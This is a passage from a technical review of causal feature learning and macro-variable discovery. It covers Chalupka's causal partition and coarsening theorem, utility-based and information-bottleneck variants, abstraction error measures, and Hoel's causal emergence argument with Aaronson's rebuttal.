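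*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects these definitions with Yablo's idea. The causal partition is the coarsest grouping in which setting the variable to any of its values has a definite effect on the outcome. For the pigeon, it divides the hues into red and non-red. In the invented cholesterol example, consistency of interventions did not decide between using the separate LDL and HDL levels and using the difference between them. If heart disease is the outcome, the causal partition puts every state with the same difference in one class, so it selects the difference.

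The paper argues for the coarsest grouping because it supports the most informative claims. This answers a challenge from the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, who compared the variable red/non-red with a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. Each has two values and determines whether the pigeon pecks, so it isn't obvious why the first is better. The first supports the claim that red cards make the pigeon peck and non-red cards don't. This implies the corresponding claim about scarlet and cyan cards, but isn't implied by it.

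### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Finding the causal classes directly would require an experiment on every possible image, and a 10 by 10 grid of black and white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Observational data is usually much easier to collect than experimental data, and in the bars example an experimenter could use it to find the four observational classes. Each causal class in that example consists of whole observational classes, so the experimenter could then test one image from each of the four and learn the effect of all the others.

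The causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational partition, a result known as the Causal Coarsening Theorem. When it is, experiments may show that some observational classes should be merged, but never that one should be split.

"Almost always" allows for exceptions. Suppose the tree and the horizontal bar each raised the chance of firing by exactly one half. Firing would then accompany half of the natural images with only a vertical bar and half of those with only a horizontal bar, so both sets would share an observational class. But if an experimenter showed these images, the chance of firing would be 1/4 for the first set and 3/4 for the second. A single experiment on that class would therefore give the wrong answer for many of its images. This exception depends on an exact tie. If the tree added 0.49 instead of 0.5, the two sets would fall into separate classes.

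The corrected theorem holds fixed both the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups images together if they are as likely as each other under every hidden circumstance. Among all the probability distributions with these two partitions, the exceptions have measure zero.

In the proof, Chalupka first describes each distribution by a list of numbers, which are the probabilities of the hidden circumstances, of the images in each circumstance, and of the behaviour given both. Two images with different effects can share an observational class only if these numbers satisfy a polynomial equation, and some choices of the numbers do not satisfy it. A polynomial equation that fails somewhere can hold only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The number of pairs of images is finite, so the exceptions for all the pairs together still have no volume.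 "Almost all" therefore means all except a set of zero volume. Exceptions can exist, but a distribution whose numbers are picked at random has no chance of being one.

An earlier version of the theorem fixed the observational partition instead, and Jiji Zhang found an error in it. Fixing the partition takes it as given that two images in the same class have equal observational probabilities. Most distributions that satisfy this one equation don't give the two images equal effects, even though equal probabilities without equal effects are rare among all distributions.

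This matters in practice because a scientist who uses the shortcut starts from the observational classes. Chalupka fills the gap by assuming that images share an observational class only because they have the same effects and are equally likely under each hidden circumstance. He defends this assumption by supposing that causal macro-variables exist in nature, in which case two images that share a class usually do so for a common reason. The shortcut does save experiments, but the saving depends on this supposition as well as on the theorem.

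### Learning the cause and changing it

To use the shortcut, the learning algorithm picks one image from each observational class, and an experimenter estimates that image's effect, for example by showing it many times and counting how often the neuron fires. The algorithm then labels every image in the class with that estimate. Finally, it trains a neural network on the labelled images to estimate the effects of new images.

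To use the cause once they had found it, Chalupka and colleagues define a manipulator function, which takes an image and a desired causal class and returns the most similar image in that class. In the bars example, a perfect manipulator would remove a horizontal bar by changing one pixel, since a bar has to fill a complete row. The algorithm learns this function through repeated experiments. It alters some images in ways that its current network predicts will change the behaviour, tests whether the behaviour changes, adds the results to the training data and retrains the network. This corrects the network where it relies on features that don't cause the behaviour.

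The method was tested on simulated images from the bars model, with random noise in about 3% of the pixels. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. At first, almost 40% of the manipulator's alterations failed to change the behaviour as intended. After twenty rounds the failure rate was about 6%, and the manipulator had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones.

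The other experiment used handwritten digits, and the behaviour was a person's judgement of which digit an image showed. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one per digit, and each altered 1,000 images so that people would see the target digit where they hadn't before, or stop seeing it where they had. Five people recruited online judged each of the 10,000 results, and the majority decided its label. This took 200 people in every round. The error fell from round to round, but the alterations became larger. The smallest change that switched a network's classification had not been enough to change people's judgement, because people accept a 9 as a 0 only after whole strokes have changed.

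These experiments show that the procedure can work when the right answer is simple and the experimenter can set every pixel. They don't test the assumption about ties, because the bars model has no coincidences by design and the digit labels already came from showing images to people.

### Grouping effects as well as causes

The method so far needs someone to specify the behaviour. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends it to effects that are also finely detailed, such as recordings from many neurons. Two images belong to the same class if each possible recording is as likely after one image as after the other. Two recordings belong to the same class if they are as likely as each other after any image the experimenter shows.

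In a simulation of 100 neurons, a horizontal bar in an image made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a rhythm of 30 beats per second with probability 0.8. The image did not affect the other half, which fired in a separate rhythm with probability 0.5. From 10,000 images and the resulting recordings, the algorithm recovered four causes (either bar alone, both or neither) and four effects (pulse alone, rhythm alone, both or neither). Grouping the recordings by how similar they looked would have split each true effect in two, according to whether the unaffected neurons were firing rhythmically.

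The rule for effects puts two recordings in different classes if one is twice as likely as the other for every image, even though the choice of image doesn't change their relative probability. The classes can therefore reflect how common a state is as well as what causes it.

### El Niño

El Niño is a period of unusually warm water in the eastern Pacific, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. The US weather agency defines El Niño as a three-month average water temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in a particular region. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) asked whether an algorithm could find these phenomena without being given the definition or the dates of past episodes.

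The data covered the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014 and consisted of 13,140 maps of east–west wind and as many of sea surface temperature. Each map was a weekly average on a grid of 9 by 55 points. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map for the same week, and the algorithm grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions. This grouping is a shortcut, because two wind maps can lead to the same average temperatures but different chances of extremes. The algorithm then grouped temperature maps by how common similar maps were under each group of wind maps.

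The researchers asked for four wind classes and four temperature classes. The table shows the approximate chance of each temperature class given the wind class, with winds described relative to the average.

| Wind | Cold American coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm American coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
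| More easterly north of the equator | 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| More easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The researchers chose the names afterwards, but temperatures in the standard region support them. Temperatures there were more than 0.5°C above normal in about three quarters of the maps in the El Niño class, and more than 0.5°C below normal in about 85% of those in the La Niña class.

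With four classes, two simpler methods did not find El Niño. One grouped the temperature maps by similarity and ignored the wind, and the other grouped pairs of wind and temperature maps by similarity. Both evidently picked up other, stronger spatial patterns in the maps. Even with up to sixteen classes, ordinary clustering never isolated El Niño and La Niña more precisely than causal feature learning did. The researchers also shuffled the maps in time, which destroyed any relation between wind and temperature. As expected, the probability of each temperature class was then nearly the same for every wind class, and El Niño disappeared from the results.

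This is good evidence that El Niño is a feature of the relation between wind and sea, not just a convention about temperature readings. It is much weaker evidence that the wind classes are causes. All the data are observational, and the wind and sea maps come from the same week, so the method assumes that the wind affects the sea and doesn't test it. The sea also affects the wind through air pressure, and nobody has proved the coarsening theorem for systems with feedback. Chalupka and colleagues wrote that, by the theorem, two wind maps in the same class are guaranteed to have the same effect on the sea, but the corrected theorem supports this only if one also rules out coincidental ties. They suggested checking the result by changing the wind in a detailed climate model.

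### Job training, newspapers and recent work

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) applies the method to data about people, including data from a US programme that randomly assigned applicants to job training or no training. The microstate was a person's age, years of education and assignment, and the outcome was the change in income. When the algorithm sorted people into two classes, it put mostly younger, trained people in one and mostly older, untrained people in the other. Many young people without training were in the same class as young people with it, which suggests that training made little difference at that age.

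An ordinary regression supported this. Among people of below-average age, the estimated effect of training on income growth was −$410, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among older people the effect was $2,889 higher, or about $2,480 in total, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the programme randomized training and not age, so the classes show whom training helped but not what would happen if someone's age or education were different.

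Another data set covered 3,347 people, some of whom received a free subscription to either the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*. Huang and colleagues replaced the details about each person with class labels and estimated the newspapers' effects on political views. The original study had found that both papers moved readers slightly to the left, though not significantly. With the class labels, the *Times* appeared to move readers to the right for most numbers of classes, but the p-values for that effect ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, so the change of sign is not evidence of a real effect. Still, a few classes could replace a longer list of personal details without changing the estimates much.

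Huang and colleagues also extended the theorem to continuous outcomes, such as income, by sorting them into bins. The results depended on the number of bins. Without binning, dividing the job-training data into four classes produced one class of only untrained people. With binning, they tried thirteen numbers of bins, from 10 to 435, and only two of them, 218 and 435, produced such a class. Randomness in the algorithm explains part of this, but a user still has little reason to trust any particular division into four classes.

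*QCC-WM* (2026), which cites causal partitions as a forerunner, builds macro-variables for predicting how a visual scene will change after an action. It uses the actions to guide the grouping and lets a state belong partly to several groups. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) groups variables instead of states. Intervening on a group means setting every variable in it, so a group containing LDL and HDL would require a value for each. This avoids ambiguity but keeps all the detail inside each group.

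### What the method takes for granted

Like ambiguity, causal classes exist only relative to an outcome, so the user must first choose at least which measurements to treat as effects. Chalupka accepts this and rejects the idea that one true set of variables describes the world. An insect may need to group what it sees by brightness and motion, while a person groups it by objects and faces. If the outcome were average US income instead of sea temperature, the same wind maps would probably fall into different classes.

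The method also assumes that someone could set the microstate to any value. This is true of pixels on a screen, but not of winds over the Pacific. Causal feature learning groups microstates by the effects they would have if an agent could bring them about, but an agent with limited powers may be unable to move the world from one causal class to another. In that case, the agent can't use the causal variable to control the outcome, even if the variable strongly affects it.

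The theorem holds for "almost all" distributions, which excludes coincidental ties because they have zero volume. But any non-trivial causal macro-variable requires different images to have exactly equal effects, so the distributions that contain one also have zero volume among all distributions. The same reasoning would therefore exclude macro-variables. Chalupka acknowledges this and replies that a science that uses macro-variables already presupposes that the equalities hold at least approximately.

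People also design some systems so that different states predict the same outcome. Suppose a thermostat raises the heater's output by just enough to cancel the cold outside. The recorded indoor temperature is then the same at every level of heating, so all those levels share one observational class. Yet setting the heater by hand would change the temperature. An agent that tested one level and applied the result to the rest would wrongly conclude that the heating level has no effect. Such cases are likely wherever a system already controls the outcome well.

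Exact equality is hard to establish from data, too. Suppose an experimenter shows each of two images 100 times, and both make the neuron fire with probability 5/6. The two estimates can easily differ by five percentage points, so an algorithm needs a rule for how large a difference to ignore. In the El Niño and job training studies, the researchers handled this by choosing the number of classes themselves. Some outcomes vary so smoothly that every microstate has a slightly different effect, and then the exact causal partition doesn't simplify anything. Huang and colleagues prove that groupings with approximately equal average effects always exist, but used ordinary clustering in their applications.

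Even with perfect data, the rule would put two states in different classes if the probabilities of their effects differed by only one in a million, just as it would if they differed by one half. An agent might never have a reason to act differently because of the smaller difference.

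## Grouping states by what the differences are worth

### Two brands of cigarette

Two actions can have slightly different effects and still be interchangeable for most purposes. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that causal feature learning misses this because it uses only probabilities. Their example uses invented figures for how smoking affects age at death.

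| Action | Dies before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% |
| Smokes another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% |

The causal partition has three classes here, because no two rows are the same. But the two brands differ by less than half a percentage point in every column, so two classes, "smoker" and "non-smoker", would usually be enough.

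In every row, death before 50 is exactly as likely as death at 90 or later, so causal feature learning merges the two outcomes, although hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. Real mortality figures would rarely match exactly, but an algorithm that works from samples has to treat nearly equal frequencies as equal, so it could make the same mistake with real data.

### Pragmatic causal feature learning

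Kinney and Watson's solution is to take the agent's preferences into account. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants a particular combination of action and outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent takes that action:

EU(*c*) = Σ<sub>e</sub> *u*(*c*, *e*) P(*e* | do(*c*))

The person in the example enjoys smoking, and prefers Marlboro, but also wants a long life.

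| Action | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 | 1,772 |
| Smokes another brand | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 | 1,729 |
| Doesn't smoke | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 1,947 |

For Marlboro, the expected utility is 0.026 × (−950) + 0.25 × 1,100 + 0.698 × 2,100 + 0.026 × 2,150 = 1,772.

Pragmatic causal feature learning puts two actions in the same class if both maximize expected utility or neither does. It puts two outcomes in the same class if their utilities are equal whatever the agent does. In the example, not smoking is one class of action and smoking either brand is the other. All four outcomes stay separate because no two columns of utilities match.

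The cause therefore always reduces to "best action" and "everything else", unless all the actions are equally good. An agent that knows only these two classes can still choose the best action. The causal partition needs exact ties to simplify anything, but this grouping rarely depends on them. Two cigarette brands can differ in many small ways and still both be worse than not smoking, so they belong together. Tiny differences matter only when they separate an action from the best one, since an action that is worse by even a millionth of a unit joins "everything else".

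Kinney and Watson also prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem. For almost all probability distributions, two actions with the same expected utility in observational data belong to the same pragmatic class. An experimenter can therefore group actions by their observed expected utility and test one from each group. But exact ties are rare among all distributions, so the earlier reservation about "almost all" applies here too. Grouping the outcomes requires no data, because it depends only on the utilities.

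### What "everything else" hides

The two brands are grouped together only because neither is the best action. An action with an expected utility of zero would be in the same class. Someone who couldn't give up smoking would want to know that Marlboro is worth 43 units more than the other brand, but the two-class variable doesn't distinguish the second-best action from the worst.

The agent must also rebuild the variable whenever its options or goals change. If not smoking is no longer an option, Marlboro becomes the best action and the classes separate the two brands, which is the distinction that Kinney and Watson called trivial. If instead the person comes to enjoy smoking more, adding 200 to every utility in the two smoking rows, Marlboro's expected utility is 1,972, compared with 1,947 for not smoking and 1,929 for the other brand. The new classes are "Marlboro" and "everything else",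 so not smoking is in the same class as smoking the other brand.

"Everything else" is usually also an ambiguous intervention, because the actions it covers can have very different effects. The variable is useful for choosing an action but not for predicting what happens if the agent chooses badly.

Kinney and Watson compared the two methods in a simulation. The cause and the effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a hidden coin toss influenced both. From 10,000 samples, causal feature learning merged causes −1 and 1 and merged effects −2 and 2. Their own method used a utility for each combination of cause and effect. It merged causes −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of 2.25, and kept causes −1 (4.5) and 1 (7.5) separate. These three classes come from the observational step, and the full definition would reduce them to two.

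The pragmatic method also merged effects −1 and 1, which the agent valued equally, and this removed the strongest relation in the data. After a cause of −2, an effect of 1 is much more likely than an effect of −1 (31.5% against 18.9%), and after a cause of 2 the figures are reversed. When merged, the two effects have a combined probability of about 50% whatever the cause. If the agent later started to care which of the two occurred, the merged variables would not help it.

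### El Niño for an agent that likes 26°C

Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the wind and temperature maps from the original El Niño study. They imagined an agent with a strong preference for water at 26°C. Its utility is about 3 at exactly 26°C, negative by 26.2°C and close to −1 from 26.3°C upwards, with the same decline on the cold side. (The printed formula omits a minus sign, without which the utility would grow without limit away from 26°C.)

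Kinney and Watson asked the algorithm for four classes of wind, but only one showed a distinct pattern. It was an extreme form of the westerly wind along the equator that accompanies El Niño, and it led to mostly bad outcomes for this agent. They conclude that the agent strongly dislikes El Niño and has little interest in other weather patterns, so it needs only two main classes of wind.

This conclusion depends on their reading of the maps and on a single preferred temperature. The utilities rate 23°C as badly as 29°C, so they don't penalize warm water in particular. An agent that preferred 24°C might well get different classes of wind from the same data.

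One could object that such a method discovers nothing about the climate and only returns the interests that someone put into it. Kinney and Watson reply that scientific discovery always serves goals, including the discovery of which large-scale states of a system matter. The smoking example also counts against the objection, because the best action there depends on a fact about the world. Marlboro has the highest utility in every age column, so the person's preferences alone favour it, and not smoking is best only because of how smoking affects lifespan. The objection does hold for the grouping of outcomes, which uses only the agent's preferences.

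### The causal information bottleneck

Another way to ignore small differences is to measure them in bits, which doesn't require a utility function. In 2000 Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck, a method for summarizing a variable *X* by a simpler variable *T* while keeping information about a target *Y*. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, adapted it to interventions. Their method chooses *T* to minimize

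I(*X*;*T*) − β I<sub>c</sub>(*Y* | do(*T*)).

I(*X*;*T*) is the number of bits of detail about *X* that the summary *T* keeps. I<sub>c</sub>, the causal information gain, is the average reduction in uncertainty about *Y* when someone sets *T*. The trade-off parameter β is the number of bits of detail worth keeping for each bit of control over *Y*. Simoes and colleagues also express it as γ = β/(1 + β), which ranges from 0 (only compression counts) to 1 (only control counts).

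In the smoking example, suppose that a third of people choose each option and that no hidden cause influences both their choice and their lifespan. Keeping all three options separate takes 1.585 bits, and merging the brands reduces this to 0.918. The choice among the three options gives about 0.071 bits of information on the age bracket in which a person dies, and merging the brands loses only 0.00004 bits of that. If each option must belong to a single class, "smoker" and "non-smoker" are the best classes for any β between about 13 and 16,000. Merging all three options is best when β is lower, and keeping them all separate is best when it is higher.

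However, bits don't measure how much is at stake. Suppose the target records both the colour of a pill and whether the patient survives. If the options are equally likely, the choice between a red and a blue pill provides one bit about the colour, while the choice between treatments with survival rates of 90% and 99% provides only about 0.03 bits about survival. With a low enough β, the method would keep the colour and discard the treatment.

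To give an intervention on *T* a definite effect, Simoes and colleagues average over the microstates, much as approximate abstraction does. They call the weights, p\*(*x* | *t*), the intervention decoder:

P(*y* | do(*T* = *t*)) = Σ<sub>x</sub> p\*(*x* | *t*) P(*y* | do(*X* = *x*))

Their experiments start from equal weights for all microstates. In the cholesterol example, this would give diets A and B a probability of one half each. They acknowledge that a real radiator warms the air in its own way, but argue that *T* is an artificial summary, so its user may decide how to intervene on it. This argument is reasonable for a geneticist who can choose each mutation, but not for someone whose heater determines how the molecules move.

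Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with known answers. The most complicated was a mouse gene with four positions, each of which could carry a mutation. A mutation at position 1 or 2 alone added one unit to body mass, and mutations at both added four, or three if position 3 was also mutated. Position 4 had no effect. The sixteen combinations therefore formed four causal classes. The strain of the mouse influenced both its body mass and its mutations at positions 3 and 4, which confounded the data.

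With γ = 1, the method found the right classes in 95% of runs, and in 98% and 100% on the two simpler systems. The ordinary information bottleneck, which relies on observed correlations, failed on both confounded systems. On the mouse gene, it missed the protective effect of position 3 and made distinctions based on position 4. The method's results are good, but the researchers gave it the correct number of classes and, for the gene, data on each mouse's strain.

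They also prove that if γ = 1 and *T* has as many values as there are causal classes, the best summary is exactly the causal partition. With a lower γ, the method gives up some control to get a simpler variable, so it can ignore differences of one in a million.

Like the causal partition, the summary depends on the target. In *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026) therefore learn a separate summary of a cause for each of its effects. In one of their simulations, the cause is a point on a plane. One effect depends on the point's distance from the centre, and the learned classes for it are concentric rings. Another depends on which quadrant the point is in, and the learned classes for it are the quadrants. Moving the point around a ring can change the second effect but not the first. Bing and colleagues also found that allowing a summary too few dimensions lost information,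 while allowing too many did no harm.

### Consistency and information loss

A modeller may want a coarse model that serves many purposes. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares ways to measure the errors of such a model. It begins with consistency error, the largest gap between the coarse model's predictions and the fine model's summarized results over a chosen set of interventions.

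In one of their examples, a laboratory wants to simplify its model of smoking and lung cancer. A model that relates smoking to a health index has a consistency error of about 0.385, while a model with a single state has an error of zero, just as a variable that never changes passes the exact test. Minimizing consistency error alone can therefore favour a model that contains no information.

Information loss corrects this by spreading the probability of each coarse outcome evenly over the fine outcomes it contains, then comparing the result with the fine model's prediction. If the smoking example had only one coarse outcome, "dies at some age", each age bracket would get a 25% chance. The true chance that a non-smoker dies between 70 and 89 is 94.8%, so the loss is large.

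But merging death before 50 with death at 90 or later loses no information by this measure. For someone who smokes Marlboro, the merged outcome has a probability of 5.2%, and splitting that evenly restores the correct 2.6% for each. Information loss depends on whether the original probabilities can be recovered, not on whether the agent would want to tell the outcomes apart.

Zennaro and colleagues define two more measures, for interventions that start in the coarse model. For any given model and intervention, information loss is at least as large as each of the other three measures, but the model that minimizes one measure may not minimize another. They showed this with a simulated medical model in which smoking affects, among other things, the chance of a car accident. In their example, one laboratory chose a simpler model of smoking and health, either for consistency or for low information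 loss, and another used it to predict accidents.

| Source of the prediction | Chance of an accident, non-smokers | Chance of an accident, smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 68% | 77% |
| Simpler model chosen for consistency | 26% | 34% |
| Simpler model chosen for low information loss | 43% | 68% |

The model chosen to minimize information loss predicted accidents better than the model chosen for consistency, though still poorly for non-smokers. The model chosen for consistency was better at classifying people by the coarse health index. It agreed with the detailed model to within a percentage point, while the other was off by 8 to 12 points.

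The choice of interventions also mattered. In a separate test on environmental causes of lung cancer, the researchers used a broad set of interventions to select one model and only the relevant ones to select another. Narrowing the set reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from about 0.25 to 0.15. So even without a utility function, the modeller's purpose affects the result through the choice of measure and interventions.

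*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compares more than thirty such scores on ten systems with known high-level descriptions. The causal information bottleneck rated valid descriptions poorly because its score also depends on details of the probabilities that are unrelated to consistency. The method may still be a good way to choose a summary, but a bad score doesn't mean a model is wrong.

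The most successful score in the comparison averages the consistency error over randomly chosen interventions. It also disturbs the variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they are irrelevant. For most of the systems examined, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid model. But an error that affects one case in a thousand takes about ten times as many interventions to find as one that affects one in a hundred, whether the error is harmless or fatal.

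### When the agent doesn't know its goals

Only pragmatic causal feature learning needs a utility function. The causal partition and the causal information bottleneck need a target variable, and Zennaro and colleagues' measures need neither.

| Criterion | What the user must supply | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal partition | A target variable | Differences that don't affect the target |
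| Pragmatic causal feature learning | An outcome variable and a utility function | The ranking of actions below the best, and differences between equally valued outcomes |
| Causal information bottleneck | A target variable, a trade-off parameter and a number of classes | Influences on the target that provide too few bits to be worth keeping |
| Minimizing consistency error | A fine model, candidate coarse models and a set of interventions | Any amount of detail, as long as the predictions that remain are correct |
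| Minimizing information loss | The same | Mainly detail that an even spread of probability can restore |

An agent that doesn't yet know its goals or which actions will be available has a reason to prefer the causal partition, provided its utilities will depend only on the outcome. Two actions in the same causal class then always have the same expected utility, so the agent never needs to tell them apart. If two actions are in different classes, some outcome is more likely after one than after the other. An agent that wanted only that outcome, and had only those two actions, would need to distinguish them. The causal partition is therefore the coarsest grouping that works for every such goal and every set of actions. An agent with a short list of possible goals can use a coarser grouping that separates two actions only if some goal on the list requires it.

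## Comparing scales by effective information

An investigator can calculate effective information from the rules by which a system moves from one state to the next, without specifying a target variable or a utility function. The investigator can calculate it for a detailed description and for each coarser one, then keep the description that scores highest. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) proposed this comparison in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* and found simple systems that show what they call causal emergence, in which a coarse description scores higher than the complete one.

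The result is surprising because it seems to break the data-processing inequality. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Varley and Hoel use the term "null hypothesis" of reductionism for the usual view that coarse descriptions are useful only because people lack the computing power to use fine ones. If causal emergence refuted this view, even an agent with unlimited computing power would have a reason to think in macro-variables.

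### Determinism and degeneracy

The calculation starts from a table that lists, for each state, the probability of every possible next state. The investigator imagines setting the system to each of its *n* states with probability 1/*n*. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state that the investigator sets and the state that follows:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state set)

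Giving every state the same probability serves the same purpose as randomizing a trial, since it stops the result from depending on how often the system normally enters each state. Hoel (2017) points out in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* that how often someone uses a light switch makes no difference to its causal connection with the bulb.

Two properties of the system determine the score. Determinism measures how precisely each state fixes the next one. It is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy measures how much different states lead to the same successors. It is 0 if all next states are equally likely overall and 1 if every state leads to the same one.

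determinism = 1 − H(next state | state set) / log₂ *n*

degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ *n*

Therefore, EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ *n*. Systems with four states, for which log₂ *n* is 2, show how the terms combine.

| What happens next | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to a different state | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| States 1 and 2 lead to 1, 2 or 3 at random, and states 3 and 4 lead to 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 bit |
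| Every state leads to state 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Every state leads to any state at random | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The factor log₂ *n* is larger for descriptions with more states. A perfect light switch scores 1 bit, while a perfect dial with 256 settings, each producing a different brightness, scores 8. A coarse description has fewer states, so it can score higher than a detailed one only if grouping states raises determinism or lowers degeneracy by enough to compensate.

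To score a coarse description, Hoel defines an intervention on a macrostate as an equal mixture of interventions on all the microstates in it. This gives a new table of transitions between macrostates. The investigator then sets each macrostate with equal probability and calculates the effective information as before.

### The eight-state machine

Hoel's main example has eight states. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* gives a simpler version that leads to the same numbers. The machine goes to state 1 from any of states 1 to 7, and stays in state 8 if it is already there.

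Suppose someone sets the machine to each state with probability 1/8. The next state is then 1 with probability 7/8 and 8 with probability 1/8. Nothing about the machine is random, so no uncertainty remains once one knows the starting state, and the effective information equals the entropy of the next state:

EI = 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.17 + 0.375 ≈ 0.54 bits

Determinism is 1, and degeneracy is 0.82 because most states lead to state 1. Multiplying the difference of 0.18 by log₂ 8 = 3 gives 0.54 again.

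Now group states 1 to 7 into a macrostate A, and call state 8 B. A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If someone sets A half the time and B half the time, the effective information is

EI = 1/2 × log₂ 2 + 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Determinism is still 1, but degeneracy has fallen to 0. The summary has two states instead of eight, yet its effective information is almost twice as high.

In Hoel's own version, each of states 1 to 7 leads to one of those seven at random. Noise, rather than convergence, now lowers the full description's effective information, so determinism is 0.18 and degeneracy is 0. The full description again has 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55), and the same summary has 1 bit.

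The gap grows with the number of states. If 1,023 of 1,024 states lead to state 1 and the last state leads to itself, the full description has about 0.01 bits of effective information, while the two-state summary still has 1 bit.

Logic circuits can behave the same way. An AND gate switches on only if both of its inputs are on. If two such gates each take both gates as inputs, they stay on when both are on and are both off at the next step in the other three cases. The pair scores 0.81 bits when all four states are distinguished, and 1 bit when described only as "both on" or "not both on". Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, a draft of the 2017 article, reports a network of six AND gates whose score rises from 2.43 bits to 3 under the coarser description, three times the figures for one pair.

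### Where the extra information comes from

Aaronson agrees that people need high-level descriptions to make predictions and explain events, but he objects that the two calculations for the eight-state machine use different inputs. Setting all eight microstates equally often puts the machine in A seven times out of eight. Setting A and B equally often means setting state 8 half the time and each of the other states one time in fourteen. The gain disappears if both descriptions use the same inputs.

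| How often someone sets state 8 | Information in the full description | Information in the two-state summary |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Each row has the same figure in both columns. Causal emergence comes from comparing the full description in the top row with the summary in the bottom row. Aaronson calls this a normalization issue. His point holds for every system, because the data-processing inequality rules out a gain whenever both descriptions use the same inputs.

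One could reply that neither row is the right one to use. Channel capacity settles this by giving each description its best inputs. If someone sets state 8 with probability *q*, the full description carries

*q* log₂(1/*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1/(1 − *q*)) bits,

however the remaining probability is divided among states 1 to 7. This is largest when *q* = 1/2, where it equals 1 bit. The capacity of the full description is therefore 1 bit, the same as the summary's.

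So the summary shows how to use the control already available over the machine, but doesn't add any. Suppose seven of the eight buttons on a panel do the same thing. Someone who presses buttons at random will usually get the same result and have little influence on what happens. A person who has noticed the pattern can instead choose between two options, the seven buttons or the eighth. That choice was always available, and a person with the full wiring diagram could work it out.

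The same holds for any system, because setting the macrostates equally often is one way of setting the microstates, and capacity is the maximum over all such ways. So no grouping can score above the capacity of the full description.

A grouping can also score below the system's capacity. In another of Hoel's examples, six states each lead to any of eight states at random, and the other two always lead back to themselves. The full description scores 0.63 bits. Hoel leaves the six noisy states out of the model, which raises the score to 1 bit. Grouping them into a single macrostate instead raises it to 1.21 bits, still below the full system's capacity of 1.25 bits. To reach that capacity, an agent would choose a noisy state about 21% of the time and split its remaining choices equally between the two reliable states. A noisy state is useful as a signal because it usually leads to one of the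 six states that the reliable ones never produce.

### Hoel's defence

Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest effective information that any permitted description of it achieves, and accepts that this never exceeds the channel capacity. Causal capacity gets closer to channel capacity as the modeller gains more ways to build a description, such as grouping states, leaving some out or holding part of the system fixed. Each method changes which interventions the calculation includes and how often.

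On his account, a macro-level description works like an error-correcting code. Suppose someone wants to send twelve binary digits through a four-state machine in which states 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to one of those three, while state 4 always leads to itself. Letting each state stand for a pair of digits takes six steps, but the noise will probably corrupt several pairs. Using states 1 to 3 for "0" and state 4 for "1" takes twelve steps and causes no errors. The second code is a good way to use the machine, but an engineer who knew all four states could adopt it too, so its success doesn't show that the complete description leaves anything out.

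Hoel also observes that such gains require some asymmetry. If a dial's settings form a closed circle and the dial is equally likely to slip by one notch at every setting, using all the settings equally often already achieves the channel capacity, so no coarser description can score higher.

The remaining disagreement is over which distribution of inputs makes the comparison fair. In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel objects to carrying the micro-level distribution up to the macro level. Doing so would require an experimenter measuring how strongly a light switch affects a bulb to weight "up" and "down" by the number of microstates in each, and so to know about the switch's atoms. In practice, experimenters flip the switch up half the time and down half the time.

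Hoel is right about how to test a switch, but the argument counts equally against the full description's low score, which comes from setting the atoms to every possible arrangement equally often. Aaronson's objection requires only that both levels use the same inputs, which can be half up and half down. A complete record of the atoms would then contain at least as much information about the effect of flipping the switch as the words "up" and "down". Comparing channel capacities also doesn't require counting atoms.

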